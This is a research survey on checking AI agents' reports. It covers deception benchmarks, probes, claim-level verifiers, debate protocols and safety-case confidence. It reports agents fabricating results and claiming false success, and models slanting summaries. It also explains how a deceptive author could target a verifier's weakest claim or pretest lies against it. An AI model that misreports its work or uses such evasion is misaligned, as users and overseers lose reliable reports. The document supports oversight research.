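*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the maximum to agents that mislead their users. It tests nine models in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, where each of 477 task variants adds some pressure, such as an official-looking notice or a corrupted file. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. A second agent wrote its own "return label" file, sent it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent received the higher task-completion score.

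The researchers counted a report as deceptive if it materially misled the user about what the record showed, whatever the agent intended. By this standard, a language-model judge flagged none of Claude Opus 5's runs, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

They then trained a probe to detect falsification, meaning explicit claims that the record contradicts. The probe scored each token in a transcript from the activations of a separate open model processing it, and each run received its highest token score. The probe's AUROC was 0.979 on 37 falsifying runs and 295 others.

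The user has to choose a threshold, which affects how many falsifying runs the probe catches. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, it caught 18.9% of the 37 falsifying runs. At 2% it caught 56.8% (21 runs), and at 5% it caught all of them.

The probe's 2% false-alarm rate applies to each turn, and a single false alarm flags the whole run. This is the weakest-link rule applied to turns instead of claims. If false alarms on different turns are independent, an honest run of 20 turns has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of avoiding them all, so the probe flags 33% of such runs.

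| False alarms per turn | Falsifying runs caught | Honest 20-turn runs flagged, if turns are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 18% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 33% |
| 5% | 100% | 64% |

The first row gives a reason to doubt independence. A probe that flagged 18% of honest runs and 19% of falsifying ones would be close to guessing at that threshold, which does not fit an AUROC of 0.979.

The AUROC of 0.979 limits the false-alarm rate per run, provided it comes from the same run scores as the catch rates. It means that the honest run scores higher in at most 2.1% of all pairs of one honest and one falsifying run. At the 2% threshold, 43.2% of falsifying runs score too low for the probe to flag them. If a share *f* of honest runs scores above the threshold, each of those runs outscores every missed falsifying run, so *f* × 0.432 is at most 0.021. At most about 5% of honest runs are therefore flagged,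 and the false alarms must be concentrated in those few runs.

If 5% of runs were deceptive, 8% of the probe's flags would be correct under independence, but at least 38% would be correct if the probe flagged no more than 5% of honest runs. Both figures are based on only 37 falsifying runs.

Controlling false alarms per run directly is safer. Sadhuka and colleagues do this in E-valuator by setting the threshold on each run's highest score, which also needs less data than setting a separate threshold for each turn. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which monitors generative models for signs that they are copying their training data, calculates the difference for runs of 18 steps with false alarms kept at 5% per run. Thresholds on the highest score need at least 19 clean runs. Separate thresholds need at least 359, because dividing the 5% equally among the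 steps allows each only 0.28%, and estimating such a rare event takes more data.

### What each check misses

The cases so far suggest checking the steps, but a judge that reads the whole run can still miss a failed result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that tell a customer a task is done when the database shows it isn't. In 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, this "false success" accounted for 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks.

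Five language models judged a sample of these runs under several prompts, including one with instructions to review each run turn by turn. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. But when it flagged a tenth of the runs, half of its flags were wrong, whereas checking the database shows definitively whether a run succeeded.

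Checking only the database has the opposite weakness, because it misses what the agent did wrong along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that an earlier version of the same benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model and task, broke a rule or misinformed the customer. The paper applies a weakest-link rule, under which a run succeeds only if it reaches the right result and passes six further criteria. On retail tasks, this rule cut GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral below a model it had previously beaten. The researchers reviewed 131 of the flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They acknowledge that the rule treats all violations as equally serious, so misquoting a policy counts as much as making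 a forbidden refund.

Step checks can also reject good work. *AgentLens* (2026) identifies 122 "lucky passes", runs in which a coding agent's fix passed the tests despite a process that looked poor. In 42, the agent had tried one thing after another until something worked, and in 41 it had fixed only a surface symptom. But in 15, the agent had found a valid solution that differed from the reference ones. Mohammadi had the same problem with a rule requiring the support agent to follow the script's exact order of steps. The rule flagged none of the clean scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 model-driven runs that the other rules had passed.

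| What happened | Reading the reply | Checking the database for the requested result | Judging the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to an eligible customer without the check | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Wrong amount refunded, right amount in the reply | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Refund claimed but never issued | Misses it | Catches it | Often misses it |
| Correct refund with an invented promise | Mostly misses it | Misses it | Mostly misses it |
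| Valid but unusual route to the right result | Accepts it | Accepts it | May raise a false alarm |

Checking only the result is enough when the check covers everything the user wants and the agent's steps can do no harm, as with a proof that Lean accepts. An agent that handles money, personal data or permissions needs its steps and its result checked, because a forbidden action can do damage even if the task succeeds, and a careful procedure can still end in failure. Its reply to the user also needs to be checked against the record of what it did. If a run must pass every check, a false alarm from any of them rejects it, so it makes sense to reject a run automatically only when it takes a strictly forbidden step or skips a strictly required one, and to send steps that are just unusual to a person for review.

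Sometimes the result isn't available in time. The clinic will learn whether the cheaper drug suits its patients only after switching them, so it has to decide from the report's claims and the steps that produced them.

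## Deceptive outputs made mostly or wholly of true claims

The clinic's report could mislead about the cheaper drug's safety in several ways. It could cite a made-up trial that found no problem with taking the drug alongside the patients' other medicine. It could omit that the two are dangerous together. Or it could truthfully say that none of the 600 patients in a trial had a dangerous interaction, when the trial admitted nobody who took the other medicine.

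Shi and colleagues call these fabrication, which produces false content; omission, which withholds relevant truths; and pragmatic distortion, which misleads with technically true statements through framing, selective emphasis or what a listener would naturally infer. Psychologists who study pragmatic distortion in people call it paltering.

A verifier that judges claims one at a time can catch only fabrication, because it does not check omitted facts and should pass a true statement even if it is misleading. It could catch paltering if the splitter wrote out the implied claim, in this case that the drug is safe in combination. But a careful splitter extracts only what the text entails, so it would leave out a claim that the text merely implies.

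Researchers have concentrated on fabrication too. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for it, while nine test for omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Lie detectors that read a model's internal activations can have the same gap. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and explicitly excludes misleading but true ones.

### A few lies among truths

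Human liars often alter a true story instead of inventing a new one. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to write a true account of an event in their lives and a deceptive version that would benefit them. The participants then marked their own lies. The deceptive versions contained about five lies each, which made up roughly a third of the words. One participant kept the journey, the junction and the other driver from a real car crash, but added a serious injury to a passenger's leg to increase the compensation.

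The instructions encouraged this mixture, because participants had to change a real event rather than invent one. The study therefore shows what mixed accounts look like, but not how often liars choose to write them.

The best classifier, a fine-tuned language model, labelled 64% of the 2,084 statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that had scored 79% on earlier collections of lies scored 56% on these statements. The deceptive statements that the best classifier missed contained fewer lies on average (4.4) than those it caught (5.3). These classifiers could not look up what had happened, so they had to judge the statements by their wording alone.

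A verifier with access to evidence would find texts with this many lies much easier to judge. In the running example, the rule that tolerates four flags would almost always reject such a report, but it accepts most reports with only one lie. A deceptive author therefore does best to tell as few lies as possible.

### Choosing which claim to falsify

One lie is enough to make an output deceptive if the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the clinic's decision rests on four claims, and the verifier is better at checking some of them than others.

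| Load-bearing claim | Chance that the verifier misses a falsehood |
|---|---|
| The new drug costs less | 2% |
| It works equally well | 8% |
| The trial patients resemble the clinic's | 20% |
| It is safe with the patients' other medicine | 50% |

The average miss rate is 20%, as in the running example. That figure is right for an honest mistake equally likely to affect any of the four claims. But an author who knows the verifier's weaknesses will falsify the last claim, where the verifier misses a lie half the time.

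The average also only loosely limits the worst case. If an author can choose among *k* claims with an average miss rate of *m*, the highest miss rate can be anywhere from *m* to *km* or 100%, whichever is lower. With four claims and an average of 20%, it could be as high as 80%. With five or more claims and the same average, the verifier could miss every lie about one of them.

The next table shows the effect on a user who applies the weakest-link rule to the four claims. The user starts by considering two possibilities equally likely: all four claims are true, or three are true and one is a chosen lie.

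| Miss rate on the chosen lie | Reports with the lie accepted | Probability after acceptance that all four claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | 43% | 66% |
| 80% | 69% | 54% |
| 100% | 86% | 49% |

In the last row, acceptance makes the user slightly less confident than before the check, because a true report has four claims that can set off a false alarm and a report with an undetectable lie has only three.

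With private access to the verifier, the author could write ten candidate falsehoods and keep one that passes, without knowing the miss rates. If each has a 20% chance of passing and the verifier's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass. A verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same claim will then pass it again in the real check. Keeping the verifier secret is only a partial defence, because frontier models share many of their errors and the author could test candidates on a different model.

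A user worried about deception needs to know the verifier's miss rate on the kind of claim it handles worst, not its average miss rate.

### When every claim is true

If a deceptive report contains no false claims, no combination rule can separate it from a sound one:

1. A perfect verifier passes every claim in the deceptive report.
2. It also passes every claim in a sound report of the same length.
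3. A combination rule uses only the verdicts and any weights attached to the claims.
4. If the weights are also the same, the rule receives identical information about both reports and must treat them alike.

Changing the weights doesn't help. When every claim passes, the weighted share, the minimum and the product are all 100%, whatever the weights. The expected harm is zero because no claim has any chance of being false. Any rule that accepts all outputs whose claims are true will accept the deceptive ones too.

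A better verifier lets slightly more of these deceptive reports through. With the running example's verifier, the rule that tolerates four flags accepts 95% of reports whose claims are all true, including the deceptive ones, and with a perfect verifier it would accept all of them.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this weakness with a benchmark called MontageLie. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A misleading version puts Amy going out with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

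The benchmark uses 1,303 source texts from television transcripts and books, each with a correct summary. A language model wrote four misleading versions of each summary by telling the same events in a different order. The easiest version reverses 80–90% of all pairs of events, and the hardest reverses 5–15%. The researchers then measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct summary above a misleading one (the AUROC again, so guessing gives 50%).

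| Method | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, fact by fact | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, facts and their order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini, so the same model did about 14 points better when it read the whole summary than when it checked isolated facts.

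DoveScore is the researchers' own remedy. It separates events from descriptions, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts. Let α be the share of facts that are events, *E* the share of events that are correct, *D* the share of descriptions that are correct, and *O* the share of event pairs in the right order. Then

DoveScore = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*.

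This is a large gain over FActScore, but only one point better than asking the same model about the whole text, and slightly worse than that on the hardest versions. DoveScore's formula helps explain why. Suppose a summary has 16 events and 4 descriptions, all correct, and the author swaps two neighbouring events. That reverses one pair out of 120, so the score falls only from 100% to 99.3%, even if the swap shifts the blame from Mike to Amy. Any score based on a proportion has this weakness.

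These summaries arguably do contain a falsehood, that one event followed another, because readers normally take a story's order as the order of events. But splitting a summary into individual facts discards that information before the verifier sees it. The judges are old. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and the others belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so current models may be much better at this task.

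### Slanted summaries of fixed facts

More recent models do slant true information when their instructions give them a reason to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Neither prompt included an instruction to mislead. The study covered 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4.

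The models kept almost everything. Even with a goal, their summaries included about 99% of the facts on each side. What changed was the presentation:

- **Order:** Favourable facts moved forward in all 12 configurations, significantly so in 11. Each summary has nine possible pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, and on average the favourable fact came first in about one more of them.
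- **Framing:** All 12 described the facts in terms that suited the goal better, for example by writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost. The average change was equivalent to one statement in five moving from neutral to favourable wording.
- **Emphasis:** Seven of the 12 gave significantly more of the text to favourable facts.

The GPT-5.4 models changed their summaries least, and DeepSeek v4 in reasoning mode changed them most. Summaries about legal matters hardly changed.

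Ordering facts favourably isn't always deceptive, and people writing for an institution do it too. But a claim-level verifier would pass nearly all of these summaries, and so would a check for missing facts.

### True posts and unsupported conclusions

True statements can also mislead a model used as a safeguard to read a whole text and judge its conclusion, as Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They showed 14 models collections of truthful posts about real news events. Each collection suggested one of 1,090 rumours without establishing it. A model first summarised the posts without seeing the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it.

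Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts said a police officer was present at the start of an attack and later reported the officer's death. A model concluded, with 92% confidence, that the officer was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so the models' mistake was treating them as supported.

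The researchers then ran each model five times and took a majority vote. The vote still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A separate judge that read the posts and all five reports accepted 58–70%. Five readings of the same posts provide little independent evidence, and a confident explanation can lead the next reader to repeat an earlier reader's mistake.

These models are also behind the current frontier. The newest, Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, had the lowest acceptance rate, at 42%. That may reflect progress, but one model is weak evidence of a trend.

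Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. If the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it, the monitor warns the model and lets it answer "uncertain". The monitor raised an alarm on 91% of the misleading collections and 4% of ordinary posts about the same events in chronological order.

The monitor improved the accuracy of four models' decisions by 11 to 29 percentage points, and by 6 to 14 points when the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated new posts. These gains are less impressive than they look, because the test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted nothing would be right 66% of the time. With the monitor, the four models reached 68–77% on the posts with fictional names, and each did worse on the originals. The warning also included an instruction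 to answer "uncertain" if the claim had only indirect support. That answer counted as correct for rumours and wrong for true claims, so some of the improvement probably comes from the models accepting fewer claims overall, true ones included.

### Errors that nobody can locate

An argument can also contain a false step that neither its author nor its critic can find. Researchers found this problem in debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems defend opposing answers. They split the argument into subclaims, choose a disputed one and split it again, until they reach one a human judge can check.

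In the experiments with human debaters described in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater knew existed but could not locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but finding them would take too much computation to be practical. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and therefore none at all. At least one of the two claims must be false, but the opponent can't always tell which. An opponent who could would be able to find the factors as the debater split the ranges into smaller and smaller ones.

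Suppose an argument has 40 steps, exactly one is wrong, and nobody has any idea which. Each step then has a 97.5% chance of being right. As in Kyburg's lottery, we can be highly confident in each step and still be certain that one of them is wrong.

The summed-doubt bound correctly gives the deceptive argument a score of zero, but it also gives zero to an honest argument whose 40 steps each carry a 2.5% doubt. A judge can hardly tell the two apart, because almost any step they check is right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish trust only in arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few.

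Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing who has to find the error:

1. A prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. An estimator assigns probabilities to them, without having to identify a false one.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until a human judges the last one.
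5. The prover earns more the larger the estimator's errors are, but only if it has named their direction correctly.

In the 40-step argument, the estimator can give each step a 97.5% probability of being true and still maintain that the conclusion is false. Whichever step the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 2.5 percentage points, and a prover that doesn't know where its error is gains almost nothing by hiding it.

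This protection means that some honest arguments can lose. An honest prover is sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of changing.

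When a conclusion needs every one of *k* claims, ρ equals *k*, because the doubts can add up. An argument from many pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. Flaws would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn that majority. If a random quarter were always flawed, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would always be overturned, so ρ is 4. A two-thirds majority of 60 studies is therefore as stable as a conclusion that needs four claims, and 15 times as stable as one that needs all 60.

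The protocol rejects a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable way to present it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs are extremely unstable in this sense, and people can trust long ones only because proof checkers almost never make mistakes.

The guarantee is a theorem about idealised debaters, not a result from trained models. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem. The estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a round. Its formula contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five and more than 10³⁶ for forty, so the prover would have to present a long argument a few subclaims at a time.

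### Adding claims about the whole

Barnes and Christiano also had trouble with debaters whose claims were each correct but misleading together. The honest debater had to dispute one of the claims, but none was wrong. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to each round about which answer the claims together supported, so that the honest debater could challenge the implication.

A user can add claims about the report as a whole to the list that the verifier checks. If the report deceives with true statements, at least one of the added claims should be false.

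| Added claim | Deception it can expose | How a sound report might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The listed claims establish the conclusion (the side-claim) | True claims that fall short of the conclusion | The verifier overlooks a valid argument that combines several claims |
| The report answers every question on a fixed list | Omission | A question doesn't apply to this drug |
| Events happened in the order the report implies | Misleading order | The text uses a flashback that the verifier misreads |
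| The wording is no more favourable than the evidence | Slanted framing | The evidence really is favourable |

The check for omissions needs a fixed list because no source can confirm that nothing important is missing. A verifier that flags every claim without supporting evidence would always flag the claim that nothing important is missing. Shi and colleagues note that testing for omissions requires someone to specify what the output should have said. The clinic could write its questions before it sees the report, including whether the drug is safe with each of the patients' other medicines. But the report could still answer that question in mild wording near the end.

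Framing is hard to judge in a single report. The clinic could ask another model for a neutral summary of the same facts and compare it with the report, as Giannouris and colleagues did. The changes they measured are clear when averaged over 160 scenarios. But in any one summary, the average change in order amounts to one pair of facts appearing in a different order, and two honest writers could easily differ by that much.

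The study by Hu and colleagues gives an idea of how many sound outputs such checks might reject. Their monitor found a post that directly established the claim in 39% of the collections promoting true claims and 6% of those promoting rumours. A user who required direct support would therefore reject 61% of the true claims and 94% of the rumours. If a claim was equally likely to be true or false before the test, passing it would raise the probability that the claim was true to 86%. If the clinic added this test to its weakest-link check of four load-bearing claims, and the errors of the two were independent, it would accept 32% of sound reports instead of 81%.

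The monitor counts a claim as supported only if a single post is enough to support it, so the test would probably be even harsher on a research report, whose conclusion usually follows from several findings together. The monitor found direct support for two of eight true claims that required some interpretation.

Looking for statements that influence the reader unusually strongly doesn't solve this either. Hu and colleagues measured how much the posts in a collection differed in their effect on a model's belief. They set a threshold that flagged 10% of collections of short, plain posts. It also flagged 81–100% of longer narratives whose evidence established their conclusions, because good evidence changes a reader's mind just as insinuation does.

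Whether an extra check is worth its false rejections depends on the stakes and on how common this kind of deception is. Let π be the share of reports that pass the other checks but mislead with true claims, *c* the share of these that the new check catches, and *f* the share of sound reports it rejects. With *V* as the gain from accepting a sound report and *L* as the loss from accepting a misleading one, the check is worth adding if

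π*cL* > (1 − π)*fV*.

A check that catches 94% of misleading reports but wrongly rejects 61% of the others is worth adding if more than about 7% of reports are misleading and the clinic's potential loss is nine times its potential gain. If the loss and the gain were equal, the threshold would be about 40%. Both figures assume that the clinic discards every report that fails. If a pharmacist reads those reports instead, a false alarm takes the pharmacist's time but the clinic can still benefit from the cheaper drug, so the check becomes worthwhile at much lower rates of deception.

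## How safety cases combine confidence in their sub-claims

In several high-risk industries, companies use safety cases to justify the safety of their installations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The format has a place for claims about the system as a whole. Researchers and AI companies have begun to adapt it to AI systems.

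### From a list to a tree

A safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the system is safe enough. Sub-claims support it, further sub-claims support those, and evidence such as test results directly supports the lowest claims. Each step can also include a side-claim that the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making such arguments more rigorous, give an example from software testing. The claim is that a test process is sound, and it has three sub-claims:

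1. The method for judging whether each test result is correct is sound.
2. The test procedure is sound.
3. The engineers tested the actual software.

All three could be true and the process could still be unsound for a fourth reason. The side-claim therefore states that these are the only threats to soundness, and it needs its own evidence, such as a systematic search for other threats. It makes the step deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if everything below it is. Without the side-claim, the sub-claims support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive eventually. Until then, they propose that software insert an unsupported side-claim, "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

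Arranging the clinic's 40 claims in a tree rather than a flat list shows which claims the conclusion depends on, whether all of them must hold or any one is enough, and what the author assumed in moving from one level to the next.

Bloomfield and Rushby also set a standard for the evidence at the bottom of the tree. It must discriminate between a claim *c* and its negation, so they compare how probable the evidence *e* would be in each case. One popular measure is

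[P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)] / [P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false)].

The score is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In the running example, the verifier passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a pass scores (0.95 − 0.20)/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 0.65. If an author finds a type of falsehood that the verifier passes 95% of the time, a pass on that type of claim scores zero.

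### Seven numbers and two answers

Assurance 2.0 includes two ways to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in the parts below it. The product method multiplies the parts' probabilities. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each part (one minus its probability) and subtracts the total from one, which gives the lower bound used earlier for the weakest-link rule. Both methods treat side-claims as further parts that must be true.

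Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both methods to part of a published template. AI developers can use the template to argue that a system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a system for types of attack that don't exist yet, so one branch of the argument rests instead on the claim that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

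Three sub-claims support this. Each has one probability based on its evidence and another for a side-claim about where that evidence came from. A fourth side-claim covers the step from the three sub-claims to the seven-day limit. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Part of the argument | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Product | One minus the doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% | 40% |
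| Staff update the safety case within five more days | 90% | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| The system goes offline within one more day | 80% | 70% | 56% | 50% |
| These three steps are enough | n/a | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Seven-day claim** | | | **17%** | **0%** |

The product is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80, or 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2 in places. The seven doubts add up to 150%, which would make the lower bound −50%, so they set it to zero.

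If the seven-day claim has seven equally uncertain parts, each part needs about 99.3% confidence under either method for the claim to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims involved. The full safety case is much larger, and with 70 such parts, each would need about 99.93%.

They are cautious about this result because the calculation assumes that the claim needs every part and that the parts are independent. The parts may not be independent, since the same team and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. They apply the independence assumption to both methods, although the sum-of-doubts bound holds without it. One step can also make up for another. If staff update the safety case in two days instead of five, a slow shutdown may still meet the seven-day limit, but both methods treat missing the one-day shutdown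 target as a failure of the whole claim.

A more thorough argument also gets a lower score. Omitting the fragment's four side-claims would leave only 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to multiply, raising the result from 17% to 43% without any improvement in the system or the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the calculated confidence by hand to credit a careful argument for its small, well-justified steps. This corrects the bias but makes the final number partly subjective.

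### One unanswered doubt

Assurance 2.0 doesn't rely on these numbers to decide whether an argument is sound. It requires a separate search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence for a claim is inadequate, though the claim may still be true. For example, the tests may have used an earlier version of the software.

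Barrett and colleagues consider two defeaters for the seven-day claim. One is that new types of attack have gone undetected for many weeks, even without AI. The other is evidence that staff have ignored shutdown procedures because decision-makers were under pressure to keep a system running.

If investigators refute a defeater, the argument stands. If they confirm it, the claim becomes unsupported, or false if the defeater directly shows it to be wrong. If they can't settle it, the claim stays unsupported. In a tree where each claim depends on everything below it, an unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one, however high the other probabilities are.

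Averaging the probabilities would hide the failure of a claim that the conclusion depends on. The seven probabilities in the fragment average 79%. If investigators confirmed that staff ignore the shutdown procedure, the probability that staff follow it would drop from 80% to zero, but the average would only drop to 67%. A user with a 60% threshold would still accept the seven-day limit, even though it depends on staff following the procedure.

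This veto resembles the weakest-link rule, which rejects most long reports because of false alarms, but a defeater leads to an investigation, so a mistaken one takes up time without causing the case to be rejected. Because investigations take time, their order matters. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that challenge the reasoning or would require the widest changes. They rank the rest by adding the probability that the defeater is real to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then dividing by the effort required. The slow-detection defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38, and the shutdown one (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85, so investigators would look at detection first. When the probability and the gain in confidence have equal weights, the gain hardly affects the ranking because it is much smaller.

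Assessors may also make an exception to the veto for a remaining doubt if they have examined it and judged the risk tolerable, since no real system is free of doubt. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is difficult for AI. The case relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee new types of attack. To accept a doubt about the monitoring, assessors must estimate the harm from an attack it misses, and nobody can foresee that harm either.

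### Two lines of argument for one claim

When a conclusion depends on all of its claims, each added claim lowers confidence in it. Confidence in a claim can rise when two separate lines of argument support it. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood called these multi-legged arguments and studied how they affect confidence in the safety of computer systems.

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use the example of a system that has passed its tests and also has a formal, mathematical verification. If either line would be enough by itself, the argument fails only when both lines fail. With confidence *b* in one line, *c* in the other and independent failures, confidence in the claim is

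1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

Two lines at 90% give 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. If the claim needed both, the result would be 81%.

Suppose the clinic has two reasons to think the cheaper drug is safe with its patients' other medicine. Patients in a trial took both drugs without harm, and a laboratory study found that neither drug affects how the body breaks down the other. Both reasons depend on the clinic's patients taking the other medicine at the usual dose, so both could fail at once if they take much more.

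Let *s* be the probability that the shared assumption is true, and *r* the probability that each line holds if it is. Confidence in the claim is then *s* × [1 − (1 − *r*)²]. In the table below, *r* changes with *s* so that confidence in each line by itself stays at 90%.

| Confidence in the shared assumption | Confidence in each line | Confidence from both lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 99.0% |
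| 98% | 90% | 97.3% |
| 95% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

In the last row, all the doubt about each line comes from the shared assumption, so the second line adds nothing. Adding more lines cannot raise confidence above *s* if they all depend on the same assumption. Checking its patients' doses would help the clinic more than looking for a third study.

### A different operator for each kind of step

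A real argument can contain several kinds of steps, so a single formula for the whole tree will be wrong for some of them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a formula to suit each step. It uses subjective logic, a version of probability theory that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

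An assessor's opinion of a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* pieces of evidence for the claim and *s* against it, they are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

To get a single probability, the assessor adds part of the uncertainty, usually half, to the belief. Eight pieces of evidence for a claim and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so the probability is 90%. If another claim has 89 pieces of evidence for it and 9 against, its probability is also 90%, but its uncertainty is only 0.02. The two claims would count the same in the product method, although one more piece of contrary evidence would reduce the first probability to 82% and barely change the second.

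The next table combines two opinions, each based on eight pieces of evidence for and none against.

| How the two opinions bear on the conclusion | Operator | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| They concern different claims, and both must be true | Conjunction | 81% |
| They concern the same claim and rest on overlapping evidence | Averaging fusion | 90% |
| They concern the same claim and rest on separate evidence | Cumulative fusion | 94% |
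| They concern different claims, and either is enough | Disjunction | 99% |

The same two opinions can therefore support anything from 81% to 99%. Cumulative fusion gives less than disjunction because it only adds up the evidence, giving 16 pieces for and none against, without assuming that either set alone would settle the matter.

Herd and colleagues also treat the link between a premise and a conclusion as something that needs its own justification, much like a side-claim. In terms of ordinary probabilities, their rule for this link is

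P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion if the premise is true) + P(premise is false) × P(conclusion if the premise is false).

The product method leaves out the second term, so it is correct only if a conclusion is always false when one of its premises is false. The second term covers cases where the conclusion is true anyway, such as when an AI system goes offline within seven days even though one step took too long. If the premise is 90% likely, and the conclusion is 95% likely when the premise is true and 50% likely when it is false, the full formula gives 90.5% and the product gives 85.5%.

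In return, the assessor has to supply more numbers and choose the right operator. An assessor who mistakes overlapping evidence for separate evidence gets 94% instead of 90%, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

### What the numbers are good for

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found that researchers usually defended a method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether a critical system was safe enough.

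Guiochet and colleagues give a formula for claims that need several sub-claims, such as "every hazard has been dealt with". Each hazard gets a weight between 0 and 1, and when engineers have fully dealt with all the hazards, confidence equals the average weight. Two hazards weighted 1 each therefore give 100%. If the assessor decides that the second hazard is minor and lowers its weight to 0.1, confidence falls to 55%, although both hazards are still fully dealt with. Leaving the minor hazard completely untreated lowers confidence only slightly further, to 49.5%. This happens because the formula uses one number for both how much a hazard matters and how far to trust the inference.

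The inputs are also a problem because they are subjective. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them less so with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after reading each other's reasoning. They used language models as the experts so that others could repeat the process. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models that share many errors may converge on the same wrong number.

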